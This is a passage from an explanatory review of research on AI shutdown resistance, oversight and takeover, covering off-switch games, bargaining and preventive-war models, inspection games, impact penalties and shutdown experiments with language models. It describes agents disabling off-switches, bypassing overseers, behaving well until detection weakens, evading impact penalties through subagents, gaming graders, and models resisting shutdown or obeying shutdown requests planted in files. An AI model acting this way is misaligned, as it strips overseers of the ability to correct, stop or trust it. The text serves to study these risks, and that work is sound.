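Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides want the highest payoff:

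| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing from the question. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

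The person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. At worst, the older code fails harmlessly. The person can now infer from being asked that the code is the newer kind, and so refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even though both reason perfectly and want the same thing, the best arrangement has the assistant bypass the person half the time.

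Always asking is one of the best policies if the person knows everything that the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything that the person knows. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which the assistant asks less often when the person knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant asks about all code when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The person can then identify the one disastrous combination of code and version, but only if the assistant asks solely about the kind of code in that combination.

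Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it ask less often. In one construction, allowing one more message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

Bypassing the person in these examples is good for that person by the measure both sides are maximising. Garber and colleagues add that this measure may leave out some of what people care about, and they leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Their game also has only one round, and it assumes that answering uses no resources and that the person never reasons badly.

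The result implies that well-intentioned agents may bypass oversight too, which makes an overseer's job harder. In the example, an overseer who banned every bypass would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. If the overseer instead excused bypasses whenever the assistant claimed to know better, an agent with other aims could easily make the same claim.

### Saklakov's confrontation game

Saklakov adds a human player to the model of takeover costs. The human can trust an AI system or preempt it by shutting it down, and the AI can cooperate or fight. The paper ranks most of the outcomes but doesn't assign them numbers. The human does best by trusting an AI that cooperates and worst by trusting one that fights. Preempting falls in between, and it goes better for the human if the AI would have cooperated than if it fights.

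The AI's choice depends on its incentive to confront, written Δ, which is the value of taking over minus the value of complying. Under Saklakov's Theorem 2, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if Δ is zero or more. The human expects betrayal and preempts, and the AI expects this and fights. If Δ is negative, peace can be an equilibrium.

Saklakov's model keeps Δ fixed, but Δ depends on p, the chance per step that the human shuts the AI down, and the human chooses p. Saklakov acknowledges this simplification and remarks that Δ would rise if the AI expected an attack. If trusting the AI means never shutting it down, then p is 0, and Δ is negative even if takeover has no cost, as the cost threshold showed. Saklakov's own formulas therefore imply that an AI the human fully trusts has no reason to fight.

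At the other extreme, the AI expects the human to shut it down after the present step. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, complying is worth 1 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so the AI fights if the cost C is below 98. Over a wide range of values of C, the AI cooperates if it expects the human to trust it and fights if it expects the human to preempt it. Saklakov first describes the game as an assurance game or security dilemma, with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium. That description fits the formulas better than the theorem does.

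The human doesn't have to trust this AI completely. If a takeover costs 10, the human can keep up to about a 1 in 800 chance of shutting the AI down at each step without giving it a reason to fight. This limit rises with the cost of a takeover, which gives people more freedom to intervene.

The violent equilibrium is not guaranteed either. In Saklakov's table, an AI that cooperates when the human preempts gets 0, and one that fights gets a payoff described only as "low". If losing a fight is worse for the AI than a quiet shutdown, that payoff is below 0 and the AI would rather submit to preemption. The human would then have no reason to preempt it. If the AI would still gain by fighting a human who trusted it, the two sides would cycle between strategies as in the inspection game. Each would act at random, and conflict would break out only some of the time.

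The theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. A human who wrongly believed that Δ was positive would shut down an AI that meant to cooperate, and an AI that foresaw this mistake might fight instead. Saklakov argues that checking the sign of Δ for a large system could be computationally intractable, which would make such mistakes likely.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

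Besides trusting or preempting each other, two sides that can hurt each other can make a deal. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model from international relations in which two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys part of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

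In the model, the two sides need not share any values, and a bargain is always possible if they agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein thinks both conditions could easily fail between people and AI systems.

Disagreement about the odds can eliminate the surplus. If people think they have a 70% chance of winning and the AI systems think they have a 60% chance, people want at least 0.56 and the AI systems at least 0.48, which together exceed the pot. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there is no past conflict to learn from, and each side may gain by bluffing. Many people may also refuse to believe that AI systems could be opponents at all, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 100%.

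Even if people and AI systems agree about everything, a deal between them can fail because one side is growing stronger. In a two-round example, each round has a new pot worth 1, and the winner of a war in the first round also gets the second pot. War destroys 20% of whatever the winner gets, so winning a first-round war is worth 1.6. If people have an 80% chance of winning now, war is worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to them. If the AI systems will have a 70% chance by the second round, they could then get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting. They won't accept less than that, so people can keep at most 0.44 of the second pot. If the AI systems let people have the whole first pot, people get up to 1.44 from peace, which is still better than war in this example.

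With a larger shift, no deal works. If the AI systems' chance of winning rises from 5% to 90%, war now is worth 1.52 to people, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.28 = 1.28. The AI systems might sincerely promise a larger share of the second pot, but they could later do better by breaking it. People therefore have a reason to attack first, and AI systems that expect this have a reason to attack even earlier.

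An off switch is particularly hard to bargain over because, as Goldstein observes, accepting one weakens an AI system's position in every later negotiation. He compares the switch to the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a decisive advantage. This gives an agent a reason to resist an off switch even if it doesn't expect anyone to use the switch soon.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AI systems with conflicting goals by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. A reliable promise not to attack would be enough to keep the peace in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it makes attacking safer for the other side, so keeping the peace requires changing the payoffs.

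In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect, because it gives neither humans nor AI systems anything to lose by fighting. Rights to trade would let the two sides make many small exchanges, and each would lose the benefit of future exchanges if it attacked. They conclude that peace would then be an equilibrium, because the gains from trade far exceed those from war.

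The two accounts are more compatible than their starting points suggest. In Goldstein's model, a large one-off bargain can fail because one side can't trust the other to honour it later. A long series of small trades needs less trust, since neither side risks much in any one exchange. But the series is worth continuing only while each side has something the other wants. If AI systems came to produce everything they needed more cheaply than people could, their gains from trade would shrink as their chance of winning a war grew. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power, because a much stronger side would lose little in a conflict.

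*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a forum post last edited in July 2026, suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people can't, though it is about bargains among AI systems. A system that could prove it would keep a promise would remove the obstacle in the two-round example, provided people could check the proof.

### POWER when others respond

Turner and colleagues left open when an agent that seeks POWER takes it from others. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends the measure to several players. It defines a player's POWER as the best result the player could get if all the others kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. A player in the same position can therefore have more or less POWER depending on what the others do.

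In the inspection game, an agent with the payoffs given above can get 2 if the overseer never inspects, 1 if it inspects 10% of the time, and 0 if it inspects 20% of the time or more. Inspection reduces the value of the agent's best action without removing any of its actions.

The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the others lose. Suppose an agent hides in one of two rooms, an overseer searches one, and whoever wins gets a point. If the agent always hides on the left and the overseer always searches on the right, the agent wins every time. But the overseer could also win every time by switching rooms, so each side has a POWER of 1, and the total is 2 even though only one point is available. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point by changing strategy, and the total is 1.

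The players' total POWER can never be less than the number of points available, because each player's best possible result is at least as good as its actual one. The two are equal only at equilibrium, when every player is already doing as well as it can against the others. As players get better at the game, unused opportunities disappear, and one can gain POWER only if another loses it. Tarsney's deferential friends, who each had absolute power over the pizza, were far from equilibrium because none of them was trying to get their own way.

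The mathematics is simple, but it shows that the single-agent measure leaves out the overseer's response. An agent that counts its options while the overseer is inattentive will overestimate what it can do once the overseer reacts. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to this work, starts from the idea that unaligned agents will eventually compete for power as they become more capable. That competition is clearest when the players' interests are directly opposed. Where people and AI systems can gain from trade, as Salib and Goldstein expect, one side's POWER can grow without reducing the other's. Turner later criticized how his theorems treat reward, and that criticism, which the article by Stavrianos repeats, applies to these results too.

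### Deterrence or delay

The inspection game above assumes that every inspection catches an attempt. As an agent becomes more capable, it may get better at hiding. If an inspection catches an attempt with probability k, the agent's expected gain from seeking power is 2 − 10ik, and an inspection saves the overseer 20k for each attempt. The equilibrium changes as follows:

| Chance that an inspection catches an attempt | Overseer inspects | Agent seeks power |
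|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% of the time | 5% of the time |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 12.5% | Always | Always |

As k falls, deterrence weakens slowly, then fails altogether below 20%, where the agent still gains from seeking power even under constant inspection. Tsebelis's result no longer holds below that threshold, because the size of the penalty determines whether inspection can deter the agent at all. With k at 12.5%, doubling the penalty to 16 lowers the rate of power-seeking from 100% to 40%.

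An agent that expects to move down this table, like the agent that delayed its takeover until its odds improved, has another reason to behave well at the start, as long as getting caught means permanent shutdown. The overseer then needs fewer inspections to deter it, and the agent's record will look as good as that of an agent that never wanted power.

Overseers who expect their threats to stop working once an agent becomes too strong have a reason to shut it down before then. But an agent that expects this has less to gain by waiting, so a policy of early shutdown could bring forward the attempt to seize power that it was meant to prevent. In Goldstein's terms, this is the logic of preventive war.

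The alternative is to stop the odds from shifting. If overseers get better at detection as fast as agents get better at hiding, k stays constant and an agent has no later advantage to wait for. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would have the same effect. He doesn't expect AI systems to agree to a cap easily, because a compromise that allows limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power.

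## Penalties for gaining options inside the reward function

Overseers can punish only the attempts they catch. A designer could instead write a penalty for gaining power into the objective that the agent maximises. The penalty would apply even when nobody is watching, because it is calculated from the agent's own predictions. But the designer has to define mathematically what counts as gaining power, and the agent has a reason to exploit any mistake in the definition.

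*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives such objectives the general form U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world and μ sets how much impact matters. The difficulty is finding a good R. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes one called attainable utility preservation (AUP). A goal's attainable utility is the best value the agent could get by pursuing that goal from its present situation.

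### How the penalty works

The designer starts with a task reward function R, which may contain mistakes, and adds a set of auxiliary goals, which are other reward functions that the agent uses only for measurement. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as it can.

Before acting, the agent compares these values with the ones it would have if it did nothing for one step. It adds up the sizes of the differences and divides by the total for doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. It then multiplies the result by a number λ and subtracts it from the task reward:

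R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

For example, suppose the operators will switch an agent off after the present step unless it disables its off-switch now. With γ = 0.9 and two auxiliary goals, the values are:

| Auxiliary goal | If the agent does nothing | If it disables the switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step while running | 1 | 10 | 9 |
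| 0.5 per step while running in its workshop | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The changes add up to 13.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives 9, so disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 9λ. If the agent receives a task reward of r on every later step that it is running, and nothing once it is off, disabling the switch adds 9r to its reward. The agent therefore disables the switch only if r is greater than λ.

Both changes in the table are increases, so a penalty that counted only losses would be zero. Turner and colleagues therefore count gains as well.

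The penalty also depends on when the comparison is made. If shutdown were two steps away, the agent could do nothing now and disable the switch on the next step. Both goals would then be as attainable after doing nothing as after disabling the switch now, so the penalty would disappear. In Turner and colleagues' version of this problem, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor they used. To fix this, they have the agent predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compare this with doing nothing throughout.

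### Experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares for at most 20 steps. In four of them it earns 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earns 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each world also contains a side effect that the reward function doesn't mention:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.
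- In Damage, it can bump into a person.
- In Correction, it can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- In Offset, it can put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.
- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and learned their values over 6,000 episodes. The full method, with λ = 0.67 and nine steps of planning, produced the best outcome in every world. In Correction, the best outcome was to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished. Changing one part of the design at a time showed what each part contributed:

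| Version | Worlds it failed |
|---|---|
| Full method | None |
| No look-ahead when comparing | Correction |
| Penalty for losses only | Correction |
| Comparison with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Comparison with never having acted | Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then moved to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It has billions of states, too many to learn the values of dozens of random goals. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network constructed from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and side effects meant disturbing green cells, which the task reward ignored. The comparison was with an agent trained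 by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% as many |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 111% as much | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The researchers evaluated the agents in their training environments and measured damage to green cells rather than resistance to shutdown. The Correction gridworld is therefore the only direct test of an off-switch in either paper, and the version without look-ahead failed it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, later combined AUP with the theory of power-seeking.

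### Why the theorems' count doesn't settle the matter

AUP works like the fixed penalty considered earlier, so counting over all rearrangements of the reward function reveals little about its effect. When the designer changes the task reward, the penalty still applies to whatever actions change the agent's abilities. In the off-switch example, if r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent still does better by disabling the switch in about a third of tasks when λ is 0.67, and in none when λ is above 1.

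The theorems help explain why the penalty works with randomly chosen goals. An agent can pursue most goals more easily while running than after shutdown, so disabling its off-switch changes how well it can pursue most of the chosen goals. In the gridworlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that a single goal worked in SafeLife for a similar reason, because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve.

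However, AUP penalizes more than gains in POWER. It adds up the size of every change, whether a goal becomes easier or harder to achieve. POWER averages over goals, so an action that helped half of them and hurt the other half equally would leave POWER unchanged but incur a large AUP penalty.

### Difficulties in measuring power

The effect of a penalty for changing things depends on the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses reward even when a clock's hands move, and it may try to stop other people's activities. In the world called Interference, such an agent blocked a pallet. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline avoids this, but if a vase would have fallen off a belt in that world, the agent rescues it, collects its reward and puts it back to be destroyed, because a surviving vase would count as a change. Comparing each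 action with doing nothing at that moment solves both problems, but the agent's earlier gains then become part of the baseline, so later penalties don't count them.

This lets an agent grow gradually with little penalty, because the penalty for equal gains shrinks as the agent grows stronger. Suppose an agent can add one computer at every step, and its only auxiliary goal pays 1 per step for each computer it has. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing for one step leaves the agent one computer behind from then on, which lowers its value by 9. If it has one computer, its value after doing nothing is 91, because it can still add computers later, so the penalty for adding one is 9λ/91, or about 0.1λ. If it has 100 computers, that value is 1,081, and the penalty for adding another is only about 0.008λ.

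λ is also hard to choose. In most of the gridworlds, a λ above 1 stopped the agent from reaching its goal, because finishing ended the episode and the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. In SafeLife, raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. If λ is too low, a valuable enough task outweighs the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed limiting how much the task can be worth, so that no success could justify an enormous impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers and adjusts λ after observing whether each action did harm, so the penalty again depends on detection.

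Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't reliably help. It reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but Turner and colleagues were surprised that it did not do so in SafeLife with four or eight goals. Auxiliary goals are useful for measurement only if the agent can estimate their values accurately.

Armstrong identified a deeper problem in a 2020 blog post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. An agent can gain power through another agent while its own abilities stay the same. In his example, a robot's task is to get somebody to press a blue button, and its auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. It builds a second robot and programs it to wait for two turns and then do whatever serves the first robot's task. The first robot can still reach the red button as quickly as before, so building the second carries no penalty. The first robot then does nothing, and because the penalty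 is measured against doing nothing, it is zero on every later step, whatever the second robot does.

Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily close this gap. The second robot could preserve the first one's abilities as long as the first behaved as the penalty calculation assumes, and act freely as soon as the first did anything else. A penalty based on comparison with a world in which the agent never acted imposes some limits. For example, if that penalty also covers losses of ability, a robot would lose reward by giving its only pair of legs to an independent helper.

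Armstrong argues that because AUP measures what an agent could do, an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future choices. For example, if a robot is allowed near the red button only when it can't reach the button quickly, it could disable its own ability to turn and then walk straight past. Satisfying many auxiliary goals at once would be harder, but Armstrong expects a capable agent to find ways to do it that people would miss.

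### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact one of several safety terms that outweigh the task. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown. The setting is the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, with one addition, which is that the assistant can send the person messages. Nayebi's assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in descending order of weight:

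1. Deference, which is +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
2. Preserving access to the off-switch.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, measured by a version of AUP that uses the assistant's beliefs about a world it can't fully see.
5. Success at the task, which must have a fixed upper and lower limit.

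The weights have to be far enough apart that lower terms can't outweigh higher ones. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any impact counts as the maximum, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The assistant then loses 14 points on deference by acting without approval and can gain at most 13 elsewhere (8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task), so it always waits for approval. If the smallest measurable impact is 0.01 instead of 1, the weight on low impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task.

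Theorem 1 shows that in a single round an optimal assistant of this kind waits for approval, leaves the off-switch working, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact, and then does the task as well as it can. This holds whatever each side knows, even if the person makes mistakes, because the assistant values deference directly. In the example from Garber and colleagues, where bypassing the person half the time raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.75, Nayebi's assistant would always ask. If it could also tell the person which code it had, the person could choose correctly every time and the average payoff would rise to 2.

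A corrigible assistant can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the assistant's plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The assistant defers perfectly, and the result is −2. To guarantee a benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the person refuses whenever shutdown has the higher expected value, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning the five terms and in planning. With the weights above and a combined error of 0.01, the assistant has at most a 2.3% chance of bypassing the person, lying or having an avoidable impact.

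The results for many rounds are much weaker than this. The proof requires the safety margins to be larger than anything the assistant could gain in later rounds. According to an appendix to the July 2025 version, adjusting the weights can achieve this only if γ is below 1/3, even in the best case. Otherwise the proof relies on clipping rewards (cutting off extreme values). Clipping only the task reward wouldn't be enough, because once γ reaches 1/2, the safety terms alone make the possible future gains too large. An agent with γ below 1/3 is far less patient than the agents that had most to gain from resisting shutdown in the decision models.

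Even for impatient agents, the bound on failure loosens quickly as rounds are added. At γ = 0.3, ten rounds multiply it by about 73,000, so a tiny error can make it meaningless. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds holds only if the task goes as well as possible in every round, and the formula then allows no error.

Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and a workshop version appeared in February 2026. The workshop version changes the baseline for measuring impact to one in which the assistant does nothing while people and the environment carry on as usual. It also adds auxiliary goals that are sensitive to changes in the chance that somebody presses the off-switch or in the assistant's own values.

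Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever stop being corrigible. This is because an agent could be built to misbehave only if a given computer program eventually stops running, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but it doesn't establish how the agent will behave afterwards.

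The design requires every agent that the assistant creates to inherit the same five terms. It treats creating an agent as a distinct action to which the designer can attach this rule. Armstrong's robot assembled its helper from parts lying around, and he doubts that a designer could specify in advance what counts as another agent.

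## Evidence from simulated and trained agents

The decision models predict that an agent that plans well and wants to keep running will resist shutdown less if its operators become more likely to catch resistance or punish it more severely, and more if they become more likely to shut it down whatever it does. To test this, researchers would give the same agent the same task many times and change one of these conditions at a time. The agent would have to know about each change and have some way of resisting that its operators might or might not notice.

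### Fines and audits

The experiments that come closest to this standard are about rule-breaking and cheating. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), an AI agent handles a purchasing request under a set of rules. It reads either nothing about a fine for breaking them or a warning that a fine of $2,400 is "unlikely but possible", that a fine of $4,800 is "possible", or that a fine of $7,200 is "likely".

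The likelihood and size of the fine rise together, so if the agent broke fewer rules under the third warning, nobody could tell which one caused the drop. Keeping the fine at $4,800 and changing only the likelihood would show the effect of likelihood alone.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) separates the chance of an audit from the size of the penalty. It studies reward gaming, in which a model learns to score well with an automated grader without giving better answers. The researchers trained language models under audits and set the penalties so that the chance of an audit times the penalty was always 1. They paired a 2% chance with a penalty of 50, a 5% chance with 20, and a 20% chance with 5. Each combination had three training runs of 600 steps.

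Frequent small penalties worked slightly better than rare large ones. Each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit raised the models' win rate with a judge by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 6.5). If heavy penalties could replace detection, as Becker held, the three combinations should have worked equally well.

The reason may be how the models learn rather than how they weigh risks. A model audited on one answer in fifty gets little information about what the penalty is for. These models also didn't have to foresee a penalty, because training adjusted their behaviour after they received one. But an agent deciding whether to resist shutdown has to predict a response it may never have experienced.

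### POWER in simulated mazes

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) of Gladstone AI measured POWER for two agents that move around a small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. POWER is the average value an agent can get from a state across many possible goals. The software they used was later released as POWERplay.

For each of many randomly drawn reward functions, the software first computes the human's best policy while the AI agent moves at random. It then freezes these policies and computes the AI agent's best policy against each, so the human never adapts to the AI agent. The researchers chose this order because they expect powerful AI systems to learn so much faster than people that human behavior will seem fixed by comparison.

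The AI agent's POWER is the value it can get on average against a human whose policies are frozen. The human's POWER is the value its old policies still get once the AI agent has adapted to them. This differs from the measure Stavrianos and Turner used for games, which scores each player by the best reply it could make.

The main experiments placed two agents in a maze with 31 cells, which allowed 961 combinations of positions. The researchers drew the agents' rewards independently, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other. They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the combinations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the best combinations for one agent were also the best for the other, while a negative correlation would mean that combinations that were good for one tended to be bad for the other.

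| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even when the agents can pass through each other. This is possible because each reward depends on where both agents are, so every move by the AI agent changes the rewards available to the human. On a smaller, nine-cell grid, the correlation was about −0.5 for independent goals and exactly 1 for identical goals. The conflict over positions disappeared once the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

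Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER by standing next to each other and so shared a reason to keep apart. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The AI agent's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared rather abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

The simulated human could not detect or punish the AI agent's actions, switch the agent off, or reduce its reward. The human followed policies fixed before the AI agent began learning. When blocking was possible, the human could stand in the AI agent's way, but only because one of those policies happened to lead there. The experiments varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could block each other, but not the chance of getting caught or the penalty for it.

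Harris called the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". This seems too strong, because the software calculated optimal policies for random rewards. The results show how POWER is distributed in a few grids, not what a trained system would do. An agent that knows its goal may also move away from states with high POWER, as Turner and colleagues showed with the fork in their appendix. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their conclusions as grounded in "anecdotal examples" and call for a more systematic study.

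The same set-up could come much closer to testing deterrence if the human could recompute its policy after watching the AI agent, and could switch the agent off at some cost. Researchers could then measure how often the agent still went to the mouth of the corridor.

### Language models told to stop

Experiments with language models involve real trained systems and something resembling an off switch. In the best-known one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

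According to Thorstad, the three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

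These conditions changed the models' goal but not the consequences of resisting, which the decision models represent as a chance of detection and a penalty. The results show that instructions can have a large effect, but they don't show whether a threat would.

A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with a stricter measure, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these results over 1,000 runs in each condition:

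| What the instructions said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

With the last two sets of instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all of their 500 runs. All three models complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had handed in their answers, when they had no unfinished work to protect.

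The condition in the last row did change the stated consequences. An agent that wanted to survive would have had more to lose by complying, so it should have resisted more, but no model did. The same instructions told the models to put shutdown first, and compliance was already at 100%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the threat of replacement would have mattered to a model with less explicit instructions. The condition also made compliance worse for the model, whereas deterrence works by making resistance worse.

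Thorstad uses these findings to question what he calls the Empirical Argument, which starts from cases in which current systems resist shutdown and concludes that some future systems will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He accepts the cases and doesn't expect opponents of the argument to deny that some leading future systems will resist in some situations. But he thinks the final step, from resistance in some situations to resistance that would lead to an existential catastrophe, needs much more evidence.

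Thorstad points out that nothing in the Palisade task did significant harm, and that a single study of a single task is a weak basis for broad conclusions. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and the DeepMind team eliminated resistance in the models it tested by clarifying the instructions further. Thorstad finds the high initial rates of resistance unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that stopping would do anything except interrupt it.

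Palisade's researchers agree with the DeepMind team that the models were largely trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive. But they reply that some models still resisted shutdown when it was given explicit priority. They also argue that a long enough search can find instructions that remove almost any behaviour, so it matters that they found the resistance in about the second set-up they tried.

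The power-seeking theorems can be relevant to a model that has no survival drive. The agents in those theorems avoid shutdown because it prevents them from reaching better outcomes, and a model with maths problems left to finish can have the same reason. But if a sentence in the instructions can reliably make the model put shutdown ahead of the task, operators have an easier remedy than deterrence. Thorstad's objection is strongest where such a sentence works. The experiments provide little evidence about goals that a model acquired in training and that instructions might not override.

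### More tasks and a way to check the request

Later work answers part of Thorstad's complaint about relying on one task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and looked at what the model did next. It tested seven models on software tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded conversations with developers. Each model was tested 3,000 times on each of the three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests.

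In these tests, the model could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from its trusted operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Before adding the signature check, the researchers had run a smaller version without it, with 300 tests per model on each benchmark. The rates on Terminal-Bench were often much higher:

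| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |

This fits the off-switch game, where a request is worth obeying only if it carries information. But the check came with other changes, including instructions that named the trusted operator and gave the model an explicit way to stop. Clearer instructions may therefore explain some of the improvement, as in the DeepMind experiment.

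A high rate of compliance with shutdown requests can also be a fault. A model that obeys almost any request to stop will look safe in a test that uses only authorised requests. When the researchers hid unauthorised requests in files that the models had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never stopped.

Biyani and colleagues also varied the reason given for the shutdown. In one request, the stated reason was an emergency elsewhere. In another, it was that the model had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text), and in a third, that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. In the tests with a signature check, non-compliance was lowest for cancellation on all three collections. We would expect this if the model keeps working mainly to finish something useful. But the requests also differed in wording and urgency, and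 in the runs without the check, non-compliance was lowest when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt.

Models did not consistently resist more when the request came later. A model trying to complete a task might resist more as it gets closer to finishing, because it gets the whole benefit at the end. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for the earliest requests to 1.2% for the latest. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because fewer of the late responses put the task first or described it as nearly finished. Qwen's own rate fell from 21.6% for the earliest requests to 2.9% for the latest, mostly alongside a drop in responses that called the request suspicious.

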